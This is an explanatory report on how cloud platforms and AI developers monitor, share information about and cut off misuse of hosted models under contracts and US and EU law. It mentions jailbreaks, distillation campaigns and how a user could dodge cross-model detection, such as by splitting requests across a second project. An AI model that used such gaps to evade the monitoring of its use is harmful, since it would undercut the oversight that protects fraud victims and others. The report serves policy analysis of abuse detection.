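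With this method, a company can still cheat with its own list. For example, the platform could add the names of people who are not its customers to find out whether Anthropic had banned them. The companies could reduce this risk by limiting the size of the lists and the number of comparisons, or by having an auditor check the entries.

It also finds only exact matches, so it misses a banned person who opens a new account with a new email address. Payment details and IP addresses would probably work better against proxy services, since they helped Anthropic connect the distillation accounts. But they would produce more false matches, because innocent people can share an IP address with an attacker.

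Suppose the platform has a million accounts, and 200 of them belong to a proxy service whose internet addresses are on Anthropic's list. If 500 honest customers use the same addresses through a VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through shared addresses, 700 accounts will match the list and only 29% of them will belong to the proxy service. Suspending every match would cut off the 500 honest customers. Reviewing each match for ten minutes would take about 117 hours, and knowing from the start that another company seemed to have banned the customer could prejudice the reviewers.

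The Frontier Model Forum says it has technical systems for exchanging information confidentially, but it does not describe them in its progress update. Neither that update nor Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns mentions private set intersection.

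## What the contracts allow and require

AWS relies on a contract when it reads a suspicious prompt, as does Anthropic when it suspends a customer. The translation firm using Claude on Amazon Bedrock has one contract with AWS and another with Anthropic, and it sets its own terms for the person who pastes in the letter. AWS and Anthropic also have an agreement with each other, which they do not publish alongside their customer terms.

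### The contracts behind one request

The firm has a contract with Anthropic because Anthropic is the seller. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models and AWS as the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a firm that uses both from one AWS account has two sellers. Customers who use Claude accept a Bedrock version of Anthropic's commercial terms, dated 18 August 2025 in a copy of the page from before Fable 5.

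The Bedrock version closely follows Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for direct customers, whose text ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025. Under both, the "Customer and its Users" may use Claude only in line with Anthropic's usage policy. The customer must answer reasonable questions about its identity and its use of Claude, and is responsible for everything done through its account, with no exception for stolen keys.

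The person with the letter has no contract with Anthropic through the application, so the firm has to make that person follow the policy. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, the customer explicitly promises to "ensure" that its end users follow the API documentation. Anthropic also gives the firm a financial reason, because the firm must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment if someone sues Anthropic because one of the firm's users broke the usage policy.

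End users may also not know who can read their text. AWS's Service Terms of 11 May 2026 make the customer responsible for giving end users privacy notices and obtaining any consent needed to process their personal data (AWS, 2026). End users will therefore probably learn about AWS's monitoring only if the customer mentions it.

On Microsoft Foundry, the contract again depends on the seller. Microsoft uses the customer's Foundry agreement to license the models that Azure sells, and adds extra terms for some of them. For the Grok models, those terms make the developer, xAI, an "intended third-party beneficiary", so xAI can enforce its own usage policy against the customer even though the customer's contract is with Microsoft. Anthropic itself sells Claude on Foundry.

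OpenRouter's customers are bound by OpenRouter's rules and by the terms of each model they use. ConductAtlas points out that a model provider can change its terms without OpenRouter changing its policy. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), dated 22 June, requires customers to agree to a model's terms before using the model. But the agreement defines the "AI Model Provider" only as the provider of the model, so when a third party hosts a model with published weights, the term could mean the developer or the host.

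OpenRouter's ordinary terms also prohibit customers from letting their own users get around restrictions on certain models. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026), the clause mistakenly read "will now allow" until 13 May 2026, when OpenRouter changed "now" to "not".

The table compares four of the published agreements.

| Agreement and date | Who may inspect text | Who else may receive it | Who may suspend access |
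|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Service Terms, 1 September 2026 | AWS, after detecting a potential violation | Authorities, for apparent child sexual abuse material | AWS |
| Anthropic's commercial terms, 17 June 2025 | Anthropic, to exercise its rights, if it receives the text | Agents and advisers who need it; others where the law requires | Anthropic |
| Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, 30 July 2026 | Google | The addendum names nobody | Google, under its main terms |
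| OpenRouter's enterprise agreement, 22 June 2026 | OpenRouter, to categorise prompts, or more widely if the customer turns on logging | The model provider; others with consent or where the law requires | OpenRouter or the model provider |

### A right to monitor is not a duty to monitor

AWS changed its monitoring clauses three times in the summer of 2026. In May, the clauses described automated detection but did not mention storage. From 1 June, they allowed AWS to store text from any Bedrock model for up to 30 days to look for violations. A copy kept by ConductAtlas shows that AWS limited this storage to certain models on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. AWS also added a right to review text after detecting a potential violation, and a clause on sending text to Anthropic.

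On 1 September AWS removed the clause about Anthropic and kept its own right of review, according to the next copy from ConductAtlas. The latest version ConductAtlas captured is dated 13 October, and its summaries record no further change to these clauses.

In an unusually worded clause, customers "agree and instruct" that AWS may review their text. A data processor is supposed to handle personal data only on its customer's instructions, so AWS has customers give that instruction in advance. They give it by accepting the contract, whether or not anyone at the firm has read the clause.

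But the clause only says that AWS *may* review the text, so AWS would not break it by failing to notice a customer who used Claude to run a fraud for six months. Other companies' clauses also allow review without requiring it. OpenRouter's ordinary terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it "screen, remove, edit, or block any Inputs" that it judges to break its rules, without notice. Section F of Anthropic's undated *Service Specific Terms* lets Anthropic retain and review data about the use of Covered Models, even if the customer has a ZDR agreement.

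Google's addendum comes closer to imposing a duty, because the customer instructs Google to store and review text, and the instruction doesn't use the word "may". Google also says in its documentation that it logs every prompt to Advanced AI models and every response from them. But the customer is only agreeing to be monitored, and the addendum would be difficult to read as a promise to a fraud victim that Google will find the fraud.

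The clearest duties fall on the customer, who must answer Anthropic's questions, give AWS the information it reasonably requests to check compliance, and promptly tell Anthropic if they believe their account has been compromised. According to ConductAtlas, OpenRouter added a similar duty to its ordinary terms in August 2026 and made customers responsible for activity under their keys unless OpenRouter's breach caused it.

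None of these terms requires the firm to read its users' prompts. Under the published wording, a firm that never checks its logs is compliant until a user breaks the usage policy, and then the firm is responsible for the violation. A careful firm will therefore want to monitor its users, but it has to decide for itself how much is enough.

### Who may pass information on

Anthropic treats a customer's prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. It may use them only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract. Those uses should include enforcing the usage policy. It may share them with employees, agents and advisers who need to know and are bound by similar confidentiality duties, or with others if the law requires it.

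Suppose Anthropic finds half of an attack in a direct customer's Claude transcripts and suspects the other half went to GPT on Bedrock. It could not send AWS the transcripts for comparison unless AWS counted as its agent or the law required the disclosure. Sending an IP address might be easier, because Anthropic's terms name only prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. But the terms also protect anything a party would reasonably understand to be confidential.

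OpenRouter's enterprise terms are stricter. They make "Customer Data" confidential and define it to include users' IP addresses, the models they used and the calls they made. OpenRouter needs the customer's consent to give this data to a third party, unless another part of the agreement allows it or the law requires it. OpenRouter has to send prompts to the chosen host to provide the service. But if a customer's request is refused and they try it on two more developers' models, telling the third developer about the first two attempts would be much harder to justify.

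Warnings can pass more easily from a model provider to OpenRouter than the other way. Under its agreement, OpenRouter expects providers to report violations to it, and either company may then suspend the customer. A provider can therefore tell OpenRouter that a hashed identity has sent a dangerous request, and OpenRouter can look up the account. The agreement does not describe an equivalent report from OpenRouter to the provider.

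Enterprise customers who turn on logging give up much of this protection. They grant OpenRouter a permanent licence to use their prompts and outputs for its business purposes, including selling them in anonymised form. But in its documentation, OpenRouter promises not to use private logs at all. The licence may be meant for the separate setting that offers a discount in return for data, but the agreement does not distinguish between the two settings.

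AWS's customer terms now do not quite match Anthropic's. In September, AWS removed a clause in which customers consented to the transfer of their text and "associated metadata" to Anthropic. Anthropic's Section F still provides for Anthropic to process data from Covered Models on cloud platforms, and it requires the customer to confirm this to the platform. If both texts are current, a Fable customer on Bedrock has agreed with Anthropic to this processing, but AWS no longer asks permission for it and says it does not happen.

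An earlier version of the same terms had no Section F, and in it Anthropic stated without exception that its technology gave it no access to customers' "instances" on Bedrock and Google's platform, including the content in them. Anthropic later made that statement subject to the rules for Covered Models. Neither version applies the statement to Foundry, where Anthropic runs Claude itself.

Under a clause that AWS introduced on 11 May 2026, customers of Claude Platform on AWS authorise the transfer of their data to Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas's summary. AWS may also share information about their usage.

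### How a customer accepts Google's addendum

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July 2026, is the most detailed of the published monitoring agreements. It amends the customer's main contract with Google and overrides any conflicting terms in that contract, as well as any earlier choice the customer made about data storage. Google may keep prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. It may check them with automated tools and, if necessary, have authorised staff read them.

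Somebody at the customer has to accept the addendum once for each project. The procedure appears in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*:

1. The user opens Model Garden, Google's catalogue of models, in the Google Cloud console.
2. The user confirms that they are acting for their organisation and have the authority to bind it.
3. Google checks that the user's account has a particular permission, `aiplatform.consents.update`.
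4. After the user accepts, the project can turn on Advanced AI models.

The permission is part of a standard administrator role, so an engineer who has the role for ordinary technical work can complete the procedure even if the company's lawyers have not authorised it. Google checks that the engineer has the permission but relies on the engineer's word that they have the authority. A company can prevent this by withholding the permission or by blocking the Advanced AI models in Model Garden.

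Accepting the addendum once covers everything in the project that Google classes as Advanced AI. In August 2026, Google Cloud listed only Anthropic's models in that class, and by November it had added OpenAI's. If a firm accepted the addendum in August to use Fable, that acceptance could therefore also cover its use of GPT Sol in the same project. Google promises 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available feature to the class.

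The addendum authorises Google to review the text but does not mention the models' developers. Anthropic receives Fable 5 and Mythos 5 logs through the separate sharing setting. Google Cloud also changed its documentation when it added OpenAI's models. In August, the documentation listed "Google" as running the automated tools that analysed the logs, and by November it listed "Google and Model Providers". If OpenAI now receives customers' text, its permission has to come from another part of the contract.

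The addendum also applies to resellers, which must put equivalent obligations into their contracts with certain customers and give Google the right to enforce them directly. For a reseller, the "project" in the addendum is the reseller's own. It may contain requests from many unrelated firms, so Google could examine those requests together.

### Whether limits on purpose prevent cross-model detection

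A platform may have permission to store text for one purpose but not another. If its contract lets it use Claude logs only to check the use of Claude, it cannot lawfully compare them with GPT logs, even when it stores both on its own machines.

Google may use the logs only to ensure "safe and compliant use of the Advanced AI in relation to the Relevant Project", and it may aggregate data for that purpose. Fable and GPT Sol are both Advanced AI. If the student sends three exam questions to Fable and two to GPT Sol in the same project, the addendum therefore seems to let Google compare all five when it suspects a breach of its rules.

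If the student uses Fable in one project and GPT Sol in another, Google holds each project's logs to protect that project. Google could argue that it cannot judge the three questions properly without seeing the other two, but a customer could reply that the addendum deliberately refers to one "Relevant Project". The wording favours the customer, though no published decision settles the matter. Someone who wants to avoid detection could create a second project.

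Ordinary Gemini models are even harder to include. Google may log suspicious Gemini prompts only to find out whether the customer has broken its policies. Fable logs might help explain a suspicious Gemini prompt, but that use would serve Gemini's safety, and the addendum covers only the safe use of Advanced AI.

Google Cloud says it may automatically process the logs for its less restricted version of Gemini 4 Argon to create "anonymized shingles" and analyse patterns of use. Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text that software can compare to find near-copies. They could reveal that many requests share the same wording, but if they are truly anonymous, Google could not use them alone to tell who sent the requests.

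AWS's terms allow wider use of stored text. Under the wording of 9 June that ConductAtlas recorded, Bedrock stores text only to find breaches of AWS's own rules or those of the models' developers, and AWS doesn't restrict this to one model or project. Comparing a customer's requests to Fable with its requests to an OpenAI model would fit that purpose, since both could be parts of one violation of AWS's own rules. But AWS stores nothing for most Claude models, so it would often have only one side of such a comparison.

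OpenRouter may categorise enterprise customers' prompts "solely for tracking and sharing user metrics", such as its public rankings. Using those topic labels to find criminals would exceed the licence, and OpenRouter does not link them to accounts anyway. It may use other customer data more broadly, to "provide and maintain the Service". That probably includes searching one account's metadata across several developers' models, since under its agreement OpenRouter is expected to detect violations.

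These contracts therefore allow a platform considerable room to detect misuse across the models it offers, but they allow two companies much less room to pool their customers' text, because confidentiality duties apply as soon as one company passes it on. A platform's private agreement with a developer could be stricter. For instance, Anthropic might have forbidden AWS to use Claude's outputs when it evaluates customers of a rival's model.

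### Who may cut off a customer

Under AWS's general rule for prohibited content, customers have two business days after a notice to remove the content before AWS may act. AWS can act immediately if the content is illegal, threatens its services or is subject to a government order. The notice period makes sense for a stolen film on a server, but a customer cannot take back a prompt that a model has already answered. For Bedrock, AWS also reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or ignore its questions.

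Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or one of its users has broken the usage policy. It will make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If the two disagree, they have 45 days to settle informally before either can begin arbitration, although the customer can ask a court for urgent relief. A small firm whose product depends on Claude could lose most of its business during those 45 days.

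The Bedrock version of Anthropic's terms contains the same right. But Anthropic does not normally see prompts on Bedrock, so it would need evidence from another source to form a reasonable belief. It would also presumably need AWS to block the customer.

Under OpenRouter's enterprise agreement, either OpenRouter or the model provider can cut off a customer's access to a model, with or without notice. The agreement gives each provider "sole control over access to its AI Model" and makes the customer responsible for contacting the provider to resolve a suspension. This may be awkward, because the provider may know the customer only by a hashed identity from OpenRouter. The claim of sole control is also hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because another host can still serve the model to a customer the first host has suspended.

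### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic used its control over access on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an export-control directive on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. AWS announced the same day that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw them from Bedrock.

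CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Blocking only foreign nationals would have required knowing the nationality of the person behind every request. AWS knows who holds an account, but the translation firm may know only its users' email addresses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

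Anthropic did not need to read a prompt or identify a customer to have the models withdrawn from a service that AWS ran. AWS had told Fable customers that their text would go to Anthropic, so the case is an imperfect example of control without access to the traffic. But Anthropic could have requested the same withdrawal for a model whose prompts it never received.

A developer can therefore stop all use of its model on a platform even if it knows very little about that use, but it might struggle to stop a single abuser there.

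### What the unpublished agreements might contain

It is unclear whether AWS had to do what Anthropic asked on 12 June or chose to. Anthropic's customer terms let Anthropic suspend access when the law prohibits the service, but AWS's obligations to Anthropic would be in the agreement between the two companies. The published customer terms do not include that agreement, Anthropic's agreements with Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's agreements with the three cloud companies, or OpenRouter's agreements with its hosts.

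Those agreements could contain the duty to monitor that is missing from the customer terms. Google says it uses its abuse monitoring to make sure customers follow Anthropic's terms, and AWS looks for breaches of developers' policies as well as its own. The platforms may have adopted these practices because developers demanded them or to protect themselves, so the practices alone do not show that a duty exists.

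Without access to the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether AWS must report an abusive Claude customer to Anthropic, or how quickly. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic can audit AWS's classifiers or demand the suspension of a single account, or who decides when the two companies disagree. A model developer might have a contractual right to a monthly list of banned customers or depend on the goodwill of a contact in the platform's security team.

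OpenRouter's contractual obligations are similarly uncertain. Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without its express approval, so OpenRouter presumably has that approval for the Claude models it offers through Anthropic. Anthropic may have attached conditions, such as a stable identifier for each user or a deadline for acting on abuse reports. The hashed identities that OpenRouter sends to some hosts may result from a condition like that, but OpenRouter says only that some hosts require them.

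## What the law permits, forbids and requires

A translation firm can agree to let AWS or OpenRouter read its prompts, but it cannot waive the rights of the person who wrote the letter it is translating. Communications and data-protection laws limit what an intermediary may do with a request, whatever its terms say. These laws treat inspecting a request, passing it to another company and reporting it to an authority as separate acts, so an intermediary may be allowed to read a prompt but not to share it.

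### Inspecting requests under American law

The Wiretap Act, the main federal law on interception, makes it a crime to use a device to acquire the contents of an electronic communication in transit. A classifier that reads a prompt on OpenRouter's servers before OpenRouter forwards it could fit that description.

The act permits interception if one party to the communication has consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The translation firm is a party because it sends the prompt, so its acceptance of OpenRouter's terms probably makes the screening lawful under federal law, even if the person with the letter has never heard of OpenRouter.

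California's wiretapping law requires the consent of every party. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had telephoned companies such as Verizon sued over Google software that processed the calls. Google argued that it was only the companies' tool. A federal judge let the case go ahead because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, whether or not it did so. The ruling decided only that the claim was plausible, and it concerned phone calls. But a platform that reserves the right to review prompts under its own rules might also struggle to argue that it is only the customer's tool.

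The Wiretap Act has another exception for communications providers. Their staff may intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. Searching for stolen keys fits this exception well, since a thief is using the provider's machines without permission. The exception applies less clearly to searching for a paying customer who writes fraudulent letters, because the fraud harms other people rather than the provider. An intermediary would be safer relying on consent for that search.

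Congress extended the act to electronic communications in 1986, and courts have not settled how it applies to AI services. A message normally has a sender, a carrier and a recipient. OpenRouter resembles a carrier because it forwards the prompt to another company. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model itself, so it could argue that it is the recipient and may read messages sent to it. Microsoft looks more like a carrier when it passes a request to Claude and more like a recipient when it runs GPT, so it might need an exception for Claude but not for GPT.

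The Stored Communications Act (*Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* in the U.S. Code) makes it a crime to get into a communication service without authorisation and obtain stored messages. A first offence for commercial gain can bring up to five years in prison. Intruders who take prompts from a host's servers might be committing this crime. The act exempts conduct that the service provider has authorised, so AWS employees who open retained prompts on AWS's instructions should not be.

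A third law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, removes many of these doubts when the aim is to stop cyberattacks. It lets a private company monitor its own information systems for a cybersecurity purpose, including information that only passes through them, and monitor another company's systems with written consent. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* grants this permission "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* and the sections printed with it require courts to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring that follows the act. They also override state laws that restrict such monitoring, which should include California's consent rule.

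The 2015 act would not help a platform that reads prompts to find fraud or weapons research, because the monitoring must be meant to protect an information system or the data in it. None of the three laws requires an intermediary to look for misuse.

### Inspecting requests under European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a prompt contains information about an identifiable person, such as the letter's author or anyone the letter mentions. For the translation itself, the firm is normally the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the cloud platform is its processor.

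Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that sets its own purpose for using data becomes a controller for that use. AWS seems to do this when it searches prompts for breaches of its own rules. Its terms have customers instruct it to carry out these reviews, which supports its claim to be a processor. But roles under the GDPR depend on who actually makes the decision, and a customer has little say if it must accept the clause to use the model.

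A platform that counts as a controller needs its own legal basis to search for misuse. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which has three conditions. The platform must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

A platform that wanted to compare every prompt to Claude with every prompt to GPT should meet the first condition easily, because the GDPR's introductory recitals mention preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests. The second would be harder to meet, because a regulator could ask why the platform had to read everyone's text if the timing of requests and internet addresses were enough to pick out most suspicious accounts. The platform would have a better case if it scored metadata for all accounts and opened text only for the few with high scores. The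 third condition depends partly on what the letter's author could reasonably expect, and the author probably doesn't expect a cloud company to keep the letter for a month.

The GDPR also has a purpose limitation rule, under which a company may collect data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Suppose Google stores Fable prompts to detect misuse of Fable, then compares them with GPT prompts from the same customer. The purpose of the comparison is close to the original one, and Google could strengthen its case that the two are compatible by restricting who sees the results. Using the same logs to decide which customers might buy Gemini would be much harder to defend. In both cases, the contractual limits on Google's logs would still apply.

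Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to the data in letters about illness, religion or politics, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify using it. The platform would need one of the article's specific exceptions, such as explicit consent, which a translation firm cannot easily obtain from everyone named in its users' letters. The platform also cannot know which prompts contain such data until a person or program has read them. These arguments follow from the regulation's wording, and a data-protection authority might weigh them differently.

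### Passing text or records to another company

When an intermediary finds something suspicious, American law treats the text very differently from other information about the customer. The Stored Communications Act forbids two kinds of services offered to the public from knowingly disclosing stored contents. These are electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for customers.

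| Who receives it | Text of a prompt | Account records without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Another company | With consent, to forward the request, or where necessary to run the service or protect the provider's own rights or property | No restriction in this act |
| The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | With a required or permitted report of child sexual exploitation | With such a report |
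| A government body | With consent, for the provider's protection, in some emergencies, under legal process, or, for police, if the provider came across apparent evidence of a crime inadvertently | With consent, for the provider's protection, in some emergencies or under legal process |

The forwarding exception lets OpenRouter send a prompt to the host that will answer it. It would not obviously let OpenRouter send the same prompt to a second developer for comparison. OpenRouter would need consent to do that, or would have to show that the disclosure was necessary to protect its own service.

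AWS would have a similar problem if it wanted to warn Anthropic about a Bedrock customer by sending the customer's prompts. The exception for protecting rights or property covers "the provider of that service", meaning AWS, so preventing damage to Anthropic's reputation would be a weak reason. If somebody's life were in danger, AWS could give the prompts to the police but not to Anthropic, because the act's emergency exception only allows disclosure to government bodies.

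The act does, however, let a provider give records without content to "any person other than a governmental entity". Under the act, AWS could therefore tell Anthropic which account had sent a million requests overnight and from which internet address. It could not volunteer the same record to the FBI without consent, an emergency or another exception. AWS's contracts and other privacy laws may still stop it from telling Anthropic.

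It is unclear whether a classifier's label is a record or the contents of a communication. Federal law defines contents as information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning". The number of requests an account sent is clearly a record, but a statement that a classifier marked 40 of its 900 requests as planning a cyberattack reveals something about what they meant, so a court might treat it as content. Some systems share a category and a severity because these seem less sensitive than the text, and such a ruling would be a problem for them. Consent in the customer's contract would avoid this problem.

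The act's age makes its scope uncertain too. For remote computing services, the ban covers text that the provider holds solely for storage or processing and isn't authorised to read in order to provide other services. If a customer authorises a platform to inspect prompts for misuse, somebody could argue that the platform does more than store and process text, so the ban no longer applies. Customers who agreed to monitoring would then have less protection against disclosure than customers who hadn't. The platform could reply that monitoring is part of running the processing service. A company that wants to share text would be unwise to depend on either argument.

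In the EU, sharing personal data counts as another use of it, so both companies need a legal basis. Lists of suspected offenders are especially risky because Article 10 of the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Two companies that compared lists of people banned for fraud would have to establish whether a suspicion of fraud counts as data about a criminal offence.

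### The 2015 information-sharing act in December 2026

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act can override the American limits, but Congress has renewed it only for short periods since its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Congress then restored it until 30 September 2026, and extended it again through a stopgap spending law that runs to 11 December.

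At the start of December 2026 the act was therefore still in force but due to expire on 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, wanted any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities were among the industries asking for that extension. But a vote to begin debate on the Senate's own defence bill had failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December, Congress still had not agreed on the spending totals it needed by the same deadline, according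 to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

While it is in force, the act lets private companies send each other "cyber threat indicators" even where other laws would prohibit it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirms in *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections* that the liability protection covers sharing between companies as well as with the government. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, credits the act's protections with giving companies the legal confidence to share.

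Before sending an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so. AWS could send Anthropic the internet address behind an attack, but it should remove the name of an uninvolved employee mentioned in the same prompt. The act leaves contracts intact, so it would not release AWS from a promise to keep a customer's text confidential. It also creates no duty to share a warning or act on one, so AWS could ignore an address that Anthropic reported without violating the act.

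### Whether AI misuse counts as a cyber threat

How the law applies depends on what the person is using the model for. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attribute of a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control.

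| Signal that one company might send another | How well it fits the act |
|---|---|
| Internet address of a proxy that uses stolen API keys | Well, because it helps identify unauthorised use of a system |
| Prompts from somebody breaking into a company's firewalls | Well, after the sender removes unrelated personal information |
| Wording of a jailbreak | Uncertain, because a model's safeguards may not protect a system or its data |
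| Accounts that copy a model's outputs to train a rival | Uncertain, because the copying may breach the developer's terms without harming a system |
| Request for help with a biological weapon | Badly, because the danger is not to an information system |
| Fraudulent letters or fake political news | Badly, for the same reason, and the law on free speech may protect some of the news |

Jailbreaks are the hardest case. The act defines a security control as something that protects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that makes a model reveal another customer's data plainly defeats such a control, but if it makes the model write a threatening letter, the system may be working normally in every respect the act mentions. A developer could argue that the jailbreak harms the model's integrity, but integrity in computer security ordinarily concerns unauthorised changes.

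The definitions also exclude an action that *solely* breaks consumer terms of service. At least on its wording, that exclusion would not cover a business customer's breach of Anthropic's commercial terms. The breach would still have to threaten a system before anyone could send an indicator about it under the act.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) takes much the same approach. Information about AI qualifies only if it meets the act's definitions. The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to life and health. But in its checklist for reporting incidents, CISA invites companies to include an adversarial prompt and the response that shows the attack worked, so the text of a prompt can be useful evidence of a cyber threat.

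The House's defence bill would add a definition of artificial intelligence and update the government's guidance on sharing. Neither change would necessarily extend the act, which concerns information systems, to fraud or biological misuse. Industry groups also link the act to Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities. That programme could help with weaknesses that AI systems discover, but it is not a channel for comparing customers' prompts.

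### Competition law and shared bans

The Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements between competitors about whom to serve. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse every customer that any of them had banned, a firm banned by mistake could lose three major suppliers at once and might sue them for organising a boycott. The firm would have a much weaker case if Anthropic warned the others and each company decided for itself after looking at its own evidence.

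The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange cyber threat indicators or help each other investigate or stop a threat. It does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, prices or future competitive plans. A cloud platform could probably share a list of internet addresses used in attacks, but not its full list of Claude customers, even to find one attacker. Private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest, would reduce this problem.

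An exchange that falls outside the exemption can still be legal. A court would normally ask whether it harmed competition and whether the companies had a good reason for it. In a 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement was about technical information on attacks, and sharing such information affects competition less than a joint decision to cut somebody off.

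Distillation is more delicate because the suspected offenders are competitors. American developers who exchange evidence about DeepSeek may be protecting their systems, but they also have a commercial interest in keeping DeepSeek out. It would be more convincing that they are protecting their systems if they kept prices and business plans out of those exchanges and each decided separately on suspensions.

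Google hosts Claude and also sells Gemini, a competing model, so it could learn how heavily a business uses Claude from a report meant to help it stop an attacker. A platform could let its security staff see such reports but not its sales staff.

### Reporting child sexual abuse material

The clearest American reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the U.S. criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires a provider to report apparent offences to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after it has "actual knowledge" of the facts. The provider may choose whether to report other facts, such as signs that somebody is planning an offence.

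Under clause (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its customers or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such facts. This wording comes from a copy of an older version on the website of the legal academic Zachary Kaufman, but PolicyRisk's summary of a newer version confirms that the rule still applies. OpenRouter's plan to screen every request is therefore voluntary, although OpenRouter may have to report what it finds.

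A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it is smaller. For later offences, the limits rise to $1 million and $850,000. A provider that submits a report must also preserve the reported material for a year. This duty can override a promise of zero data retention for the flagged request, but it does not extend to everything else the customer sent.

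The duty applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, but routers and AI platforms fit these categories imperfectly, so it is unclear whether the duty covers them. The law also does not specify whether a classifier's flag alone gives a company actual knowledge. A match to a known abusive image is strong evidence, while a text classifier's score of 0.6 may be only a reason to look more closely at the prompt.

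Much disturbing text also falls outside the reporting duty. The duty covers child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child, but federal law on child pornography applies to visual material. Some of the role play that Permiso recorded through its leaked key might therefore not require a report, even though it plainly broke the rules of AWS and the developer.

### Reporting other misuse in the United States

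For most other crimes, American law allows but does not require an intermediary to report. A provider may give the government both text and records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception would probably cover a user who asks how to poison a named neighbour that evening, but probably not one who writes fraudulent letters to pensioners, even though the letters are criminal.

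The provider may also give the police text that seems to concern a crime if it obtained the text inadvertently. That exception would cover an engineer who came across the fraud while repairing a fault. A classifier that a company built to find fraud would not find it inadvertently in the usual sense. The company could still rely on consent, or wait for the police to obtain a court order.

Police who already have a suspect can use the Stored Communications Act to make a provider disclose data. They need a warrant for text that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less, but a subpoena is enough for basic account details, including the customer's name, payment method and assigned network address. They can also order a provider to preserve evidence for 90 days, and extend the order once for another 90, so that a log normally deleted after 30 days is still there when they get a warrant.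 The order covers only evidence the provider has "in its possession", so it cannot recover prompts if OpenRouter never stored them.

A new federal rule will require many companies to report cyber incidents but will not cover most misuse of models. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the rule was still under government review on 1 October 2026 and would probably take effect in early 2027. Companies in sectors such as finance and information technology would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. They would have to report only incidents that they suffer themselves. If a customer used Claude on Bedrock to attack a hospital, the hospital might have to report it, but AWS probably would not, because its own systems would have worked as designed.

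### What the AI laws ask of developers and intermediaries

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider, usually its developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against attacks, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.

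Those duties still apply when another company runs the model. Anthropic has to watch for serious incidents involving Claude on Bedrock even though it normally cannot read the prompts there. The Act does not give it a right to AWS's logs, so it would need AWS's cooperation or other evidence, such as reports from victims.

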